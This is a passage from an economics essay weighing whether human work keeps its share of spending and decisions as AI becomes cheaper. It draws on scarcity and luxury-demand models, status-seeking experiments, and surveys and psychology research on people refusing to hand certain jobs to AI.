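This is also why a mild taste for human work is enough. When K is 8, machine goods provide 94% of the consumer's utility but get only 7% of her spending. Their share is small because prices depend on what a little more of a good is worth, and doubling her machine goods from 8 to 16 would add only 0.003 units of utility. If her taste for human goods were a tenth as strong, the labor share would still reach 93%, at a K of 10.6 instead of 8. A weaker taste only delays the rise in the labor share, whereas in the previous section's model, when σ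 was above 1, a stronger taste only delayed its fall.

The result depends heavily on the utility of machine goods having a ceiling, though Trammell points out that the ceiling need not be 10. If their utility instead grew with the logarithm of K, each doubling of K would halve the value of another unit, and the labor share would stay constant. If utility grew faster, the labor share would fall toward zero. With a utility of 10√K, for example, the labor share is 7% when K is 1 and 0.7% when K is 100.

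A ceiling is plausible for any fixed list of goods. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and excellent food would presumably prefer one concert ticket to a second warehouse of the same things. A ceiling is much less certain if inventors keep adding to the list, which is one of Trammell's own objections.

The formula also assumes that machine goods don't affect how much people enjoy human ones. That assumption fits concerts better than medical diagnoses. A patient whose AI has already found the right diagnosis gains little from hearing it again from a doctor, apart from any value she places on the human contact. Even where the formula applies, it protects the spending and labor shares but not the decision share. If each unit were a decision, humans would make one in nine when K is 8, and their share would keep shrinking as K grew.

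Trammell argues that standard growth models miss the scarcity effect because they treat all goods as a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into new machines at a constant rate. In these models, labor keeps its share only if building machines requires labor. In Trammell's model, machines can build machines, and only some kinds of consumption require people. Faster machine-building then raises the labor share sooner. If K grows by 30% a year, it goes from 3 to 8 in less than four years, and the labor share rises from 20% to 93%.

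### Human work as a luxury

Demand is homothetic if, at the same prices, someone with twice the money buys twice as much of everything. It is non-homothetic if the share of the budget spent on each good changes with the size of the budget, even when prices don't change. A good is a luxury if its income elasticity is above 1, meaning that a 1% rise in income raises demand for it by more than 1%, and a necessity if its income elasticity is below 1.

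In Trammell's formula, human goods are a luxury. Suppose nearly everyone has a budget of 1, and there are 5 machine units and 1 human unit per person. Machine units then cost about 0.1 each and human units about 0.5. The first machine unit adds ten times as much utility as the first human unit and costs a fifth as much, so a poor person buys only machine goods. At the same prices, people with other budgets would divide their spending as follows.

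| Budget | Share spent on human goods |
|---|---|
| 0.38 or less | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 81% |

Once her budget passes 0.38, she buys one more machine unit for every extra human unit. The human unit is about five-sixths of the cost of each pair, so the share of her spending that goes to human work levels off near that fraction.

One rich person can buy more human hours by outbidding her neighbors, but a whole population can't, because the total number of hours is fixed. If everyone's budget doubles, the extra demand mostly pushes up wages. Luxury demand may therefore raise human workers' pay a lot without giving anyone more human attention.

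### The relational sector

Imas builds his argument on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much of it, so their spending moved to manufactured goods and then to services. Farming, the sector that automated fastest, became a smaller part of the economy even though it fed more people.

Imas expects AI to do the same to everything it can produce. As AI makes these goods cheaper, real incomes rise, and people spend the gains on what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what buyers pay for. The sector extends well beyond art and handicrafts to teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He says that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also thinks demand for such work is slow to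 run out, partly because people value what others can't have.

Rising incomes are the main force in this account, and they are reinforced by Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services with little productivity growth to become relatively expensive because their employers must match wages elsewhere. Imas welcomes this tendency because the rising expense is also someone's income, though people usually bring it up to complain about the price of schools and hospitals. He argues that resistance to automation in the relational sector could last even after machines can do the work, because customers are paying for the work not to be automated.

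His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But the company's chief executive credited ceramic cups and comfortable seats as well as handwritten notes, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the baristas.

Imas claims less than Trammell's formula implies. He accepts that the labor share may fall and argues only that it will remain substantial. He also limits the argument to rich countries and worries about poorer ones whose economies depend on making commodities for export.

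An obvious objection is that people have been getting richer for two centuries, yet machines put most weavers and cabinetmakers out of work in that time. Imas answers that most households were still too poor to pay for more than a shirt's basic function, so they bought cheap shirts. He expects spending to shift back toward human work once basic goods cost very little. He may be right, but this answer makes the theory hard to test, because both a decline in human crafts and a revival would fit it.

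### What economists know about income and spending

The claim that income matters most comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, which appeared in the journal *Econometrica* the following year. In their model, a household's relative spending on any two sectors, i and j, follows

log(spending on i / spending on j) = (1 − σ) log(price of i / price of j) + (1 − σ)(ε_i − ε_j) log C + constant

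C measures real consumption, roughly how well off the household is. Each sector has its own ε, which determines how demand for it responds to income. When σ is below 1, a sector takes a larger share of spending as it becomes relatively expensive (the first term), and a sector with a high ε takes a larger share as people get richer (the second term).

Without the second term, this is the previous section's model of buyers who use both humans and AI, in which the ratio of human to AI spending was M^σ × R^(1−σ). The second term lets M, the taste for human work, grow with income. In many older models, income affects the mix of spending less and less as people get richer. Here the effect does not shrink, which matters because the argument is about incomes far above today's.

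Comin and colleagues fitted the model to surveys of American and Indian households and to data from 39 countries since the Second World War, averaging 42 years per country. For the average American household, they estimated income elasticities of 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. Households above and below the median income gave similar results, so the effect didn't seem to weaken among richer people. Comin illustrates the point in Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021) by asking whether someone who earns more would rather buy a new refrigerator or help pay for a child's college education.

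The researchers then asked how much of the movement of workers between sectors came from rising incomes and how much from changing prices. Income accounted for 98% of the shift between agriculture and manufacturing and 73% of the shift between manufacturing and services. Imas's figure of over 75% comes from the July 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues.

These percentages describe only the changes within countries that the model predicts. For services relative to manufacturing, its predictions have 57% as much variance as the data. An earlier US study by the economist Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how he grouped sectors and partly to his assumption that buyers respond less to the price of services as the economy grows.

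A more serious problem for the argument about AI is that "services" covers more than human work. In the American household data, the category includes rent, utilities and television subscriptions, which involve little human contact. Even for education and health care, the data show only that richer people want more teaching and treatment, not that they want a human to provide it. A family that doubled its spending on AI tutors would also count as spending more on services.

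Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, in *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, come closer to measuring demand for human work. They estimate that changes in household income explain 42% of the increase in high-skill workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the increase for low-skill workers. Income alone would therefore have raised low-skill workers' relative wages about twice as much as they actually rose, so other forces must have held them back. This is good evidence that richer households create demand for particular kinds of workers, but customers had no machine alternative for most of that work.

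Imas has also written a technical note that formalizes his argument. Velikov summarizes it in *What Will Be Scarce?* as combining the kind of demand that Comin and colleagues use, productivity that grows at different rates in different sectors, and a desire for what others lack. Trammell objects that the note's model leaves out the new kinds of goods that AI would help invent.

### Comparing rich and poor households

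Imas also points to how rich households already spend. In the US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2022, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth. The ratio was much larger for categories such as in-person dining, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods and services.

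A category is a luxury if the top fifth spends more than 4.3 times as much on it as the bottom fifth. If the top fifth spent 8.6 times as much, the category's share of their budget would be twice its share of the bottom fifth's, which implies an income elasticity of roughly 1.5.

Such a comparison shows what people with different budgets buy when they face much the same prices and products, which separates the effect of income from the effect of falling prices. It is also reasonable evidence of what a poor household would do if it alone became rich, provided that rich and poor households are otherwise alike, which they often aren't. For example, a couple who both work long hours may eat in restaurants because they have no time to cook, and would be happy for a robot to cook instead.

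The comparison is much weaker evidence of what happens when everyone gets richer. Rich households partly buy the time of people who earn less, and that time becomes more expensive when those people's wages rise too. The products on sale also change. In a reply to Imas, Trammell argues that nobody could predict how an American with $40,000 would spend it in 2026 by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. In 2022, no cheap AI could teach a class or run a restaurant as well as a person, so the spending in the survey could reflect a taste for good teaching, a taste for human teachers, or both.

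### How fast willingness to pay must grow

Suppose that the most a buyer will pay for a human decision, as a multiple of the AI's price, grows as her income to the power η. If η is 2, doubling her income quadruples her limit. She can stay with humans permanently only if

η × (growth rate of income) ≥ growth rate of R

If income grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year and R at 30%, η must be at least 10. With annual compounding, the minimum is 8.9. If R doubled every year, η would have to be about 23.

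Cheaper AI might also make incomes grow faster. When the price of something falls, real income rises roughly in proportion to the share of the budget spent on it. Suppose that AI's price falls at a rate of 30% a year and that nothing else makes people richer. If people spend a tenth of their budget on AI, their real income grows 3% a year and η must be 10. If they spend half, their real income grows 15% a year and an η of 2 is enough. So the income effect helps human workers most once people already spend a large share of their budget on AI.

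Let Δ be the income elasticity of human work minus that of AI work. For buyers who use both, in the model that Comin and colleagues use, the ratio of human to AI spending stays constant when Δ equals (σ − 1) times the growth rate of R divided by the growth rate of income. For the ratio of human to AI decisions to stay constant, Δ must equal σ times the same quotient. The table shows the smallest Δ that prevents a decline when R grows ten times as fast as income.

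| | Δ needed to keep the spending share | Δ needed to keep the decision share |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | none | 5 |
| σ = 1 | none | 10 |
| σ = 1.1 | 1 | 11 |
| σ = 2 | 10 | 20 |

The widest gap in the American household estimates is 0.83, between services and food. That gap would preserve the human share of spending only if σ were below about 1.08. Comin and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.26 for their broad sectors, but a human doctor and an AI doctor are surely much closer substitutes than medicine and groceries.

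Income effects of ordinary size are therefore decisive for the human spending share only when σ is at or slightly above 1. The share holds up without them if σ is below 1, and they are far too small to preserve it if σ is well above 1. In either case, they can't preserve the decision share unless R grows little faster than income.

A fixed-sum premium meets a much easier condition, because if AI's only advantage is cost, the premium only has to keep up with the human's fee. The previous section's buyer would pay $120 extra for a $100 doctor. If the doctor's fee rises with wages at 3% a year, it passes $120 after about six years, and if her premium is still $120, she will switch to AI once it is nearly free. She can stay with the doctor for about 12 years if her premium grows half as fast as the fee, and indefinitely if it grows as fast.

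If wages rise in step with income, the premium people will pay for a human decision needs an income elasticity of about 1 to keep up with the human's fee. That would make human decisions neither a luxury nor a necessity in the economic sense. A lower elasticity would be enough for a buyer whose income grows faster than wages, perhaps because she owns shares in AI companies. But if AI's decisions also get better, the premium has to cover their growing advantage in outcomes as well as the fee.

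An elasticity of 1 is a modest requirement and much more plausible than an η of 10. But neither Imas nor Comin and colleagues measured how the premium for a human over an equally good AI changes with income. Chan and Cutler's planned experiment on doctors and AI could provide a first estimate by comparing respondents with different incomes, though it too would compare them at a single date.

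## The case that status and exclusivity keep humans in demand

A premium for human service could keep pace with rising incomes if part of people's desire is to have more human service than their neighbors. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described how wealthy people spend conspicuously to display their wealth. People value a positional good because they have more of it than others, or because others lack it. A table at a restaurant that turns most people away is a positional good, whereas a hot meal mostly is not.

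The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that competition for positional goods gets fiercer as societies grow richer. Growth can give everyone more shirts but can't put everyone in the top tenth. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. They argue that when machine-made work is everywhere, work that is credibly human-made becomes positional.

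### A constant share of spending

Suppose a town has H hours of human service a day and can't add to them. Someone who buys h of those hours and m units of AI service has a utility of

(1 − β) log m + β log(h / H)

Here h/H is her share of the human service, and β is the weight she gives to that share. Because of the logarithms, 1% more of either service adds a fixed amount of utility, however much of that service she already has. She therefore does best by spending a fraction β of her budget on humans and the rest on AI, whatever the two cost.

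The table shows a town of 1,000 people with 1,000 human hours a day. Everyone starts with $100 a day to spend, and β is 10%.

| | AI unit costs $1 | AI unit costs 1 cent | AI unit costs 1 cent and budgets double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human hour | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Human hours per person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI units per person | 90 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Human share of spending | 10% | 10% | 10% |
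| Human share of all units | 1.1% | 0.011% | 0.006% |

Doubling everyone's budget doubles the price of an hour but adds no hours, so nobody gets ahead of her neighbors.

The constant share comes from the logarithms, though, not from status. A buyer with an ordinary taste for human service, β log h, would spend the same amount, because a buyer who cares about status cannot affect H. The logarithms set σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI service, equal to 1.

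Status is a reason to think that σ won't rise as AI improves. A free AI adviser may give advice as good as a human's, but it can't give its user the distinction of having a human adviser when most people don't. Improving the AI doesn't change this if everyone has it.

### Paying more when others can't have it

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tests whether people value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. In the paper's model, if the excluded person who wants the thing most values it more than the buyer does, the buyer adds a fraction α of the difference to her own valuation. For example, if she values a print at $4, that person values it at $9, and α is 0.5, she will pay $6.50. If everyone who misses out values it at less than $4, she will pay only $4.

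In the first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight could spend some of the $15 they had just earned on a custom T-shirt. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and a randomly drawn price decided who got a shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 without exclusion and $5 with it. Imas's statement that willingness to pay roughly doubled is based on these medians. The average offer rose less, by $1.69, or nearly 50%.

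In the second experiment, 274 participants bid in groups, with one shirt auctioned per group. Randomly barring two of six people raised bids about twice as much as enlarging the group from four bidders to six. The effect was much weaker when the people barred were those who had said they wanted the shirt least.

Imas and Madarász then ran an online experiment, in which participants could not see each other, and offered a print of a painting by one of the two researchers. They asked 446 people what they would pay if one, two or three others each faced a coin toss that might bar them from buying. Among participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer rose from $3.67 when one other person faced a toss to $4.35 when three did. The average offer did not rise among those who knew that the others wanted the print less. In the first group, 51%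 offered more as the number of people facing exclusion increased, while 20% offered less.

In the last experiment, 100 people priced the same print twice, once assuming that anyone could buy it and once assuming that a random 40 of them could not. The median offer rose 50%, from $4 to $6, though Imas has since described this too as nearly a doubling.

These careful experiments are strong evidence that the motive exists, but the sums were small and the goods were shirts and prints, not services. Exclusion also raised offers only when the people who might miss out wanted the item badly enough, so exclusivity can magnify a desire for human service but can't create one. Imas and Madarász make a similar point about fake diamonds, which give their owners no such boost because hardly anyone wants one. By the same reasoning, if most people came to prefer AI doctors, few would envy someone who had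 a human doctor.

### Exclusive work by humans and by AI

In *Art and the machine* (2026), Graelin Mandel and Imas studied how AI involvement affects the value of exclusivity. People bid real money for physical art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed. Imas reports that being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. He thinks bidders regard anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

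Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that different groups of bidders saw different versions, and that the comparison was between one copy and 500. He also said that exclusivity made no difference to AI-made prints, which is hard to reconcile with the 21% unless that figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

On the first set of figures, a human print that sold for the same price as an AI print in an edition of 500 would sell for 19% more than the AI print if each were the only copy (1.44/1.21 = 1.19). A fixed premium for human work of 19% of the AI's price would delay a buyer's switch to AI by about three months if R, the ratio of human to AI cost, doubles every year.

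But this premium may not be fixed. The 44% is a percentage of what people would pay for a human print with many copies, at today's incomes and with today's AI. It is consistent with a premium that grows as people get richer, stays the same, or vanishes once AI art is good enough. The same is true of the T-shirt results. Imas expects exclusivity to make up more of a product's value as incomes rise, because comparison with others has no natural end point, but neither set of experiments varied income or AI's advantage.

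As McGurk and Khachaturov note, Mandel and Imas also found that even slight AI involvement disproportionately lowered the value of an artwork. If the same is true of services, a doctor who consults an AI before deciding could lose much of her premium, at least with patients who find out.

Other experiments have found no premium. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and labeled it as written by a human or by AI. Readers rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, yet they would pay as much money and do as much work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The result is compatible with a taste for exclusivity, since anyone can read a copy of a story and so nobody gains an advantage over others by reading it. The art auction by Lane and colleagues is harder to reconcile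 with such a taste, because an artwork can be exclusive, yet bids for human and AI works were almost identical.

### When a higher price attracts buyers

Some positional goods may sell better when they cost more, which economists call a Veblen effect. McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish this from an ordinary premium for human work and acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented it for human-made goods competing with AI. If the effect existed for such goods, it would protect demand for human work unusually well, because rising fees would attract buyers.

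Imas and Madarász argue that raising a good's price could make it more valuable to those who can still pay, because poorer people want it but can no longer buy it. They cite a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that when a credit card became available to people on lower incomes, its existing holders became keener on a more expensive and exclusive card.

However, cheaper AI makes human service more exclusive only if it also raises human wages or widens the gap between people who can afford human service and people who can't. A doctor who charges $100 excludes the same people whether the AI alternative costs $50 or five cents. If everyone's budget grew while she still charged $100, seeing her would confer less status every year.

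### Being served and being in charge

People can gain status from being served by humans or from being the human who decides, and the two support human shares of different things. Status from being served supports the human share of spending, and wages with it, but it can't support a large human share of decisions, because the service has to stay rare to confer status.

Sellers may have an incentive to keep human work rare. In the experiment with 100 buyers, a seller whose costs were at least $2 per print would have made more profit by turning away 40 buyers at random. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that human work could command high prices and still provide a living for few people. Trammell notes that labor's share of income could hold up only because of the earnings of a few top entertainers, while typical wages shrank as a fraction of the economy.

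Human service can also be prestigious without involving a human decision. Talking to Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor who delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient while machines do everything else. He would count the doctor's role as relational work if patients paid more for it. Those patients would be paying for a human even though an AI made the decision.

Status from being in charge works in almost the opposite way. The chair of a charity's board may work for nothing, and some people pay a great deal to run things. Trammell points out that buyers of sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous restaurants often accept a lower return than they could have earned elsewhere. This premium is measured against the earnings at stake, so better AI threatens it more than cheaper AI does.

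This kind of status can keep humans making decisions, particularly visible ones, but it creates little demand for anyone else's labor. It may not preserve real authority either. An owner who approves whatever the AI manager proposes still has the best seat in the stadium and his name in the papers. He has a reason to keep making the decisions himself only if the people he wants to impress can tell whether he does.

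### Other things to compete over

Trammell doubts that status rivalry will favor human work, because people can compete over many other things. Natural beaches, historical artifacts and cleared flight paths for private jets will stay scarce however many machines there are. He adds that human entertainment is currently a small part of the economy. The US arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1% of GDP, compared with 1.2% for mining, and its wages account for less than 0.6%.

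Imas concedes that land, energy and computing power may also absorb much of people's income, but he does not concede that they will crowd out human work. The logarithmic model partly supports him. A buyer who gives human service, beaches and artifacts a weight of 5% each spends 5% on each, however cheap machine goods become, so competition from the other two limits the human share without driving it to zero. But this assumes she wants each of them separately. If she only wants to be ahead of other people, and a beach house impresses them as much as a private chef, she will buy whichever is cheaper, and every rise in wages makes her less likely to choose the chef.

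Human work does have something that beaches lack. Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, argues that people who buy art are entering into a relationship with the artist and want to know the story behind the work. That, he says, is why fans pay thousands of dollars to see a concert when the recording costs next to nothing, and why a flawless copy of the Mona Lisa wouldn't make the original any cheaper. The concert is good evidence for his case. The Mona Lisa is better evidence for Trammell's, since it is a historical artifact whose price pays no living painter. (Whoever sold it would still have the money to spend, possibly on concerts.)

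Trammell's next category is contest goods, which people buy to beat a rival. Their value depends on how much of them the rival has. Machines could supply all of his examples, which include weapons, legal services, marketing, cybersecurity and beauty products.

Suppose two companies are in a lawsuit over $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. Each will spend $25,000, the point at which another dollar of legal work adds a dollar to its expected winnings. If AI makes legal work a thousand times cheaper, each company buys a thousand times as much, still spends $25,000 and still has an even chance of winning. Spending on contests can therefore persist however cheap the work becomes, just as spending on a fixed supply of human service can.

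Trammell regards this as a natural central case and accepts that it would keep the labor share from rising to 100% without driving it to zero. The share spent on a contest could also fall, for example if legal work beyond some amount no longer affected the verdict. Or it could rise indefinitely, as might happen in an arms race where the side that spends more is almost certain to win. The best argument against an indefinite rise is that rational rivals won't, on average, spend more between them than the prize is worth. Lawsuits and advertising campaigns have limited prizes, so spending on them can't take up the whole economy, though spending on a war for national survival might.

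Trammell's last and most damaging objection is that people can win status by owning productive assets that others admire, instead of buying something useless such as a monument or an entourage. He suspects this is partly why Elon Musk founded SpaceX and Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin. In its purest form, this rivalry is over who is richest. Trammell argues that once machines can build machines without human labor, two people competing to own the most capital could in principle be enough to push labor's share of income to zero. However much an owner values having a human chef, if he reinvests 95% of his income in machines built by machines, he can pay other people at most the remaining 5%.

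In the conversation with Patel, Imas replied that returns on capital will fall once people have as much as they want of what it produces, and the rich will then have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. This argument holds for someone who invests in order to consume later, but not for someone who wants to be the richest, because lower returns slow his rivals too and leave the ranking unchanged. Imas has stronger evidence in how billionaires behave now. They buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, and he observes that they spend perhaps too much of their time online, trying to get other people to discuss their thoughts. Machines can't replace the audience for someone who wants a human one, but people are rarely paid to listen.

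## The case that some decisions must stay human whatever the cost

Someone who wants a human chef for the status might settle for a beach house instead. Other people think that only a person should sentence a defendant or look after a small child, and they say no saving would change their minds. If they mean it, they won't switch to AI however large its cost advantage grows, because they have no premium for it to exceed.

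### No rate of exchange

Economists call such a ranking a lexicographic preference because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A patient with a lexicographic preference for human doctors ranks every human doctor above every AI, and considers price and success rate only when choosing among the humans.

If R, the ratio of human to AI cost, starts at 1 and doubles every year, a buyer who will pay up to a million times the AI's price for a human decision switches to AI after about 20 years. A buyer with a lexicographic preference for human decisions never switches, because no sum of money makes up for losing the human.

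Economists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no such function exists for a lexicographic preference between two things that both vary continuously. Suppose a patient cares first about how many minutes a human spends on her case, and considers money only to break ties. Ten minutes with a dollar must get a higher number than ten minutes without one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Every other length of time needs its own gap, and no two gaps can overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers). But there are more possible lengths of time than there are fractions, so they can't all have their own gap.

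The theorem doesn't apply if the only thing she cares about in a decider is whether it is human. Suppose she gets one point for a human decision, plus y/(1 + y) points for y dollars' worth of everything else. Money can never earn her a full point, so she would rather be penniless with a human doctor than rich with an AI one. Trammell's formula for machine goods had a similar ceiling. A buyer might therefore refuse an AI at any price without objecting to it on principle, because more money would benefit her so little.

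Taken literally, strict priority leads to odd behavior that hardly anyone shows. The patient would spend her last dollar on a human opinion about a mild rash before she bought food. She would also pay any sum to raise the chance that a human decides by one in a billion.

### Basic needs first, or a rule for everyone

A more sensible version ranks basic needs first, human decisions second and everything else third. Suppose a household earns $30,000 a year and needs $28,000 for food, housing and other basics, and human doctors would cost it $3,000. It can't afford them, so it uses AI. If its income and the doctors' fees both grow by 3% a year while the basics cost the same, it can afford the doctors after two years and can keep them from then on.

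This calculation does not depend on R. Growing wealth makes the preference easier to honor, the opposite of what happens with a fixed percentage premium. The exception is a household whose idea of the basics grows as fast as its income, because it will never feel able to afford the doctors.

Legal and professional rules apply whatever people prefer, so a patient who would happily take an AI's prescription may still need a doctor's signature. McGurk and Khachaturov call the signer's work accountability labor, which buyers value because the worker bears the risk of being wrong. Their examples include physicians, lawyers and licensed engineers. A more accurate AI doesn't threaten this work directly, because replacing the worker would require a machine that can take on legal and moral liability. They describe the result as a floor maintained by law rather than economics, and they see changes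 in regulation as the main threat to it.

### What people put off limits

The most detailed evidence on how much work people would reserve for humans comes from *Performance or Principle*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Friis and Riley (2025). They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants gave two ratings to each occupation they saw, first with AI as it was at the time, then with an imagined AI that did the job better and at lower cost. They also rated how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in the job, from 1 to 7.

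Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI at its current ability, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. They opposed automating 12% however good or cheap AI became, because they found it morally repugnant.

| Occupation | Moral repugnance (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
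| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

These are survey answers about hypothetical machines, and respondents did not have to pay for their preferences. Riley suspects in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts happening, so the 12% could be too low as well as too high. The scores for single occupations are also rough, because the survey's 23,570 ratings come to about 25 per occupation. That is too few to tell whether people mind an AI priest more than an AI nanny.

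Respondents did not want to hand over another 30% of occupations even to a better and cheaper AI, but they did not class these as repugnant to automate. Jobs that met resistance include baker, sports medicine physician and nuclear reactor operator. This resistance looks more like a large premium for human workers than an absolute refusal. Respondents heard only that the AI was better and cheaper, and some might accept it if it were a thousand times cheaper.

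About 94% of the same respondents favored using current AI to help human workers, and nearly 96% favored using a more advanced version. Most of them would presumably accept a priest who lets an AI draft his sermons. Their moral objection is to replacing the person, which leaves open how much of the work the person does.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, looked more directly for people who would not respond to benefits. The researchers asked representative samples of Americans about uses of AI including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. If that was true of most opponents of every use, at least 3% of Americans would oppose the least controversial use regardless of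 its benefits, and at least 22% would oppose the most controversial. These people could be the minimum share of buyers who never switch to AI.

The researchers also tested whether these attitudes predicted behavior, which is rare in surveys. They invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. The effect is large, but someone with an absolute objection would not have used AI at all, and opposing AI art is different from insisting on a human judge.

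Participants who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for opposing it, so someone who says that AI lawyers make too many mistakes may still object when the mistakes stop. This complicates the more optimistic reading of Friis and Riley's survey, that most resistance will fade as AI improves. But Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's PhD, stresses in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that those who moralize AI are a minority.

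### How firm such refusals are

Survey questions about principles often leave out what people would give up by following them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers didn't mention how well the weapons would perform or how many civilians they would spare, because they wanted to measure moral opposition alone. Agreement with such a question shows that someone holds a principle, but not what would make them give it up.

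Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with questions about the environment and human life. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) defined protected values as absolute values that people resist trading for other things, particularly money. They argued that these values are rules about actions rather than results. Someone who thinks it wrong to cut down an ancient forest therefore tends to think it just as wrong when the forest is small. If she has to choose between the forest and something else she values, she gets angry or persuades herself that the choice isn't necessary.

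Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people kept to these values when questioned. In one experiment, participants considered eight kinds of harm, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and said whether any benefit could justify each. The researchers then asked some of them to imagine benefits great enough to justify half of the harms. The proportion of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% for those harms but hardly changed for the others.

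Another experiment varied the risk. Participants imagined being regulators deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat, which might kill some people who ate it or wipe out wild species. Some answered that a given harm was unacceptable at any probability. Taken at face value, that answer should rule out a tiny risk as firmly as a large one. Yet when the benefit was certain, these participants approved the wheat 43% of the time if the risk of harm was one in ten million and 7.5% of the time if it was one in ten.

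Perhaps they treated one in ten million as zero. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment people with protected values also became more willing to accept a harm when the harm was smaller. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This seems a little too dismissive, given that more than two thirds of the absolute refusals held in the experiment with imagined benefits. Baron and Leshner also point out that their results concern what people say about policy and can't predict behavior.

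Later work is mixed. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin used two methods to test whether people with protected values ignore quantities, and the two methods gave different answers. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the choice was framed, while the framing easily swayed people with few such values. So some people may really refuse to compromise, while a larger group only sound as if they would refuse.

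Whether people accept a trade-off also depends on what they have to give up. In experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people were outraged by anyone who put a money value on something sacred, and then felt a need to reaffirm their own morals. Philip Tetlock calls trading something sacred for money a taboo trade-off. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying patients. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade-off they had found outrageous once someone presents it as tragic or routine.

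This suggests that people will resist AI very differently depending on whether it saves money or lives. A hospital that replaces its doctors because AI is cheaper is asking patients to trade human care for money, which is the kind of exchange people find taboo. If AI saves more lives, patients are instead weighing human care against lives. Baron and Leshner found that in about two thirds of conflicts between two protected values, people did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one. Patients who would refuse to give up human doctors for any amount of money may therefore do so for a modest improvement in survival.

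### When the human is measurably worse

Suppose a disease is fatal unless someone diagnoses it in time. Human doctors catch it in 90 patients out of 100, and an AI catches it in 99. A patient who insists on a human doctor raises her own risk of death from 1% to 10%. That may be unwise, but the choice is hers. A rule that reserves diagnosis for humans would lead to nine more deaths per 100 patients than using the AI, and some of the dead would be people who would have chosen the AI.

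Judges are a harder case, because the person who suffers from a judge's mistake is usually the defendant. Suppose human judges convict 20 innocent people in every 1,000 trials and an AI would convict 5. The public may feel better with a human judge, but that preference isn't enough to justify convicting 15 more innocent people, so supporters of a rule requiring human judges need a moral reason for it.

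The economist Daniel Susskind discusses several arguments for keeping some decisions human. One, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, is that only rational beings can exercise moral judgment and a machine can only copy it. Another is that only a human can be morally responsible for a decision. A third, which he takes from the philosopher John Tasioulas, is that there is solidarity when one human judges another, because both share the same rational nature and the judge could in principle be in the defendant's place.

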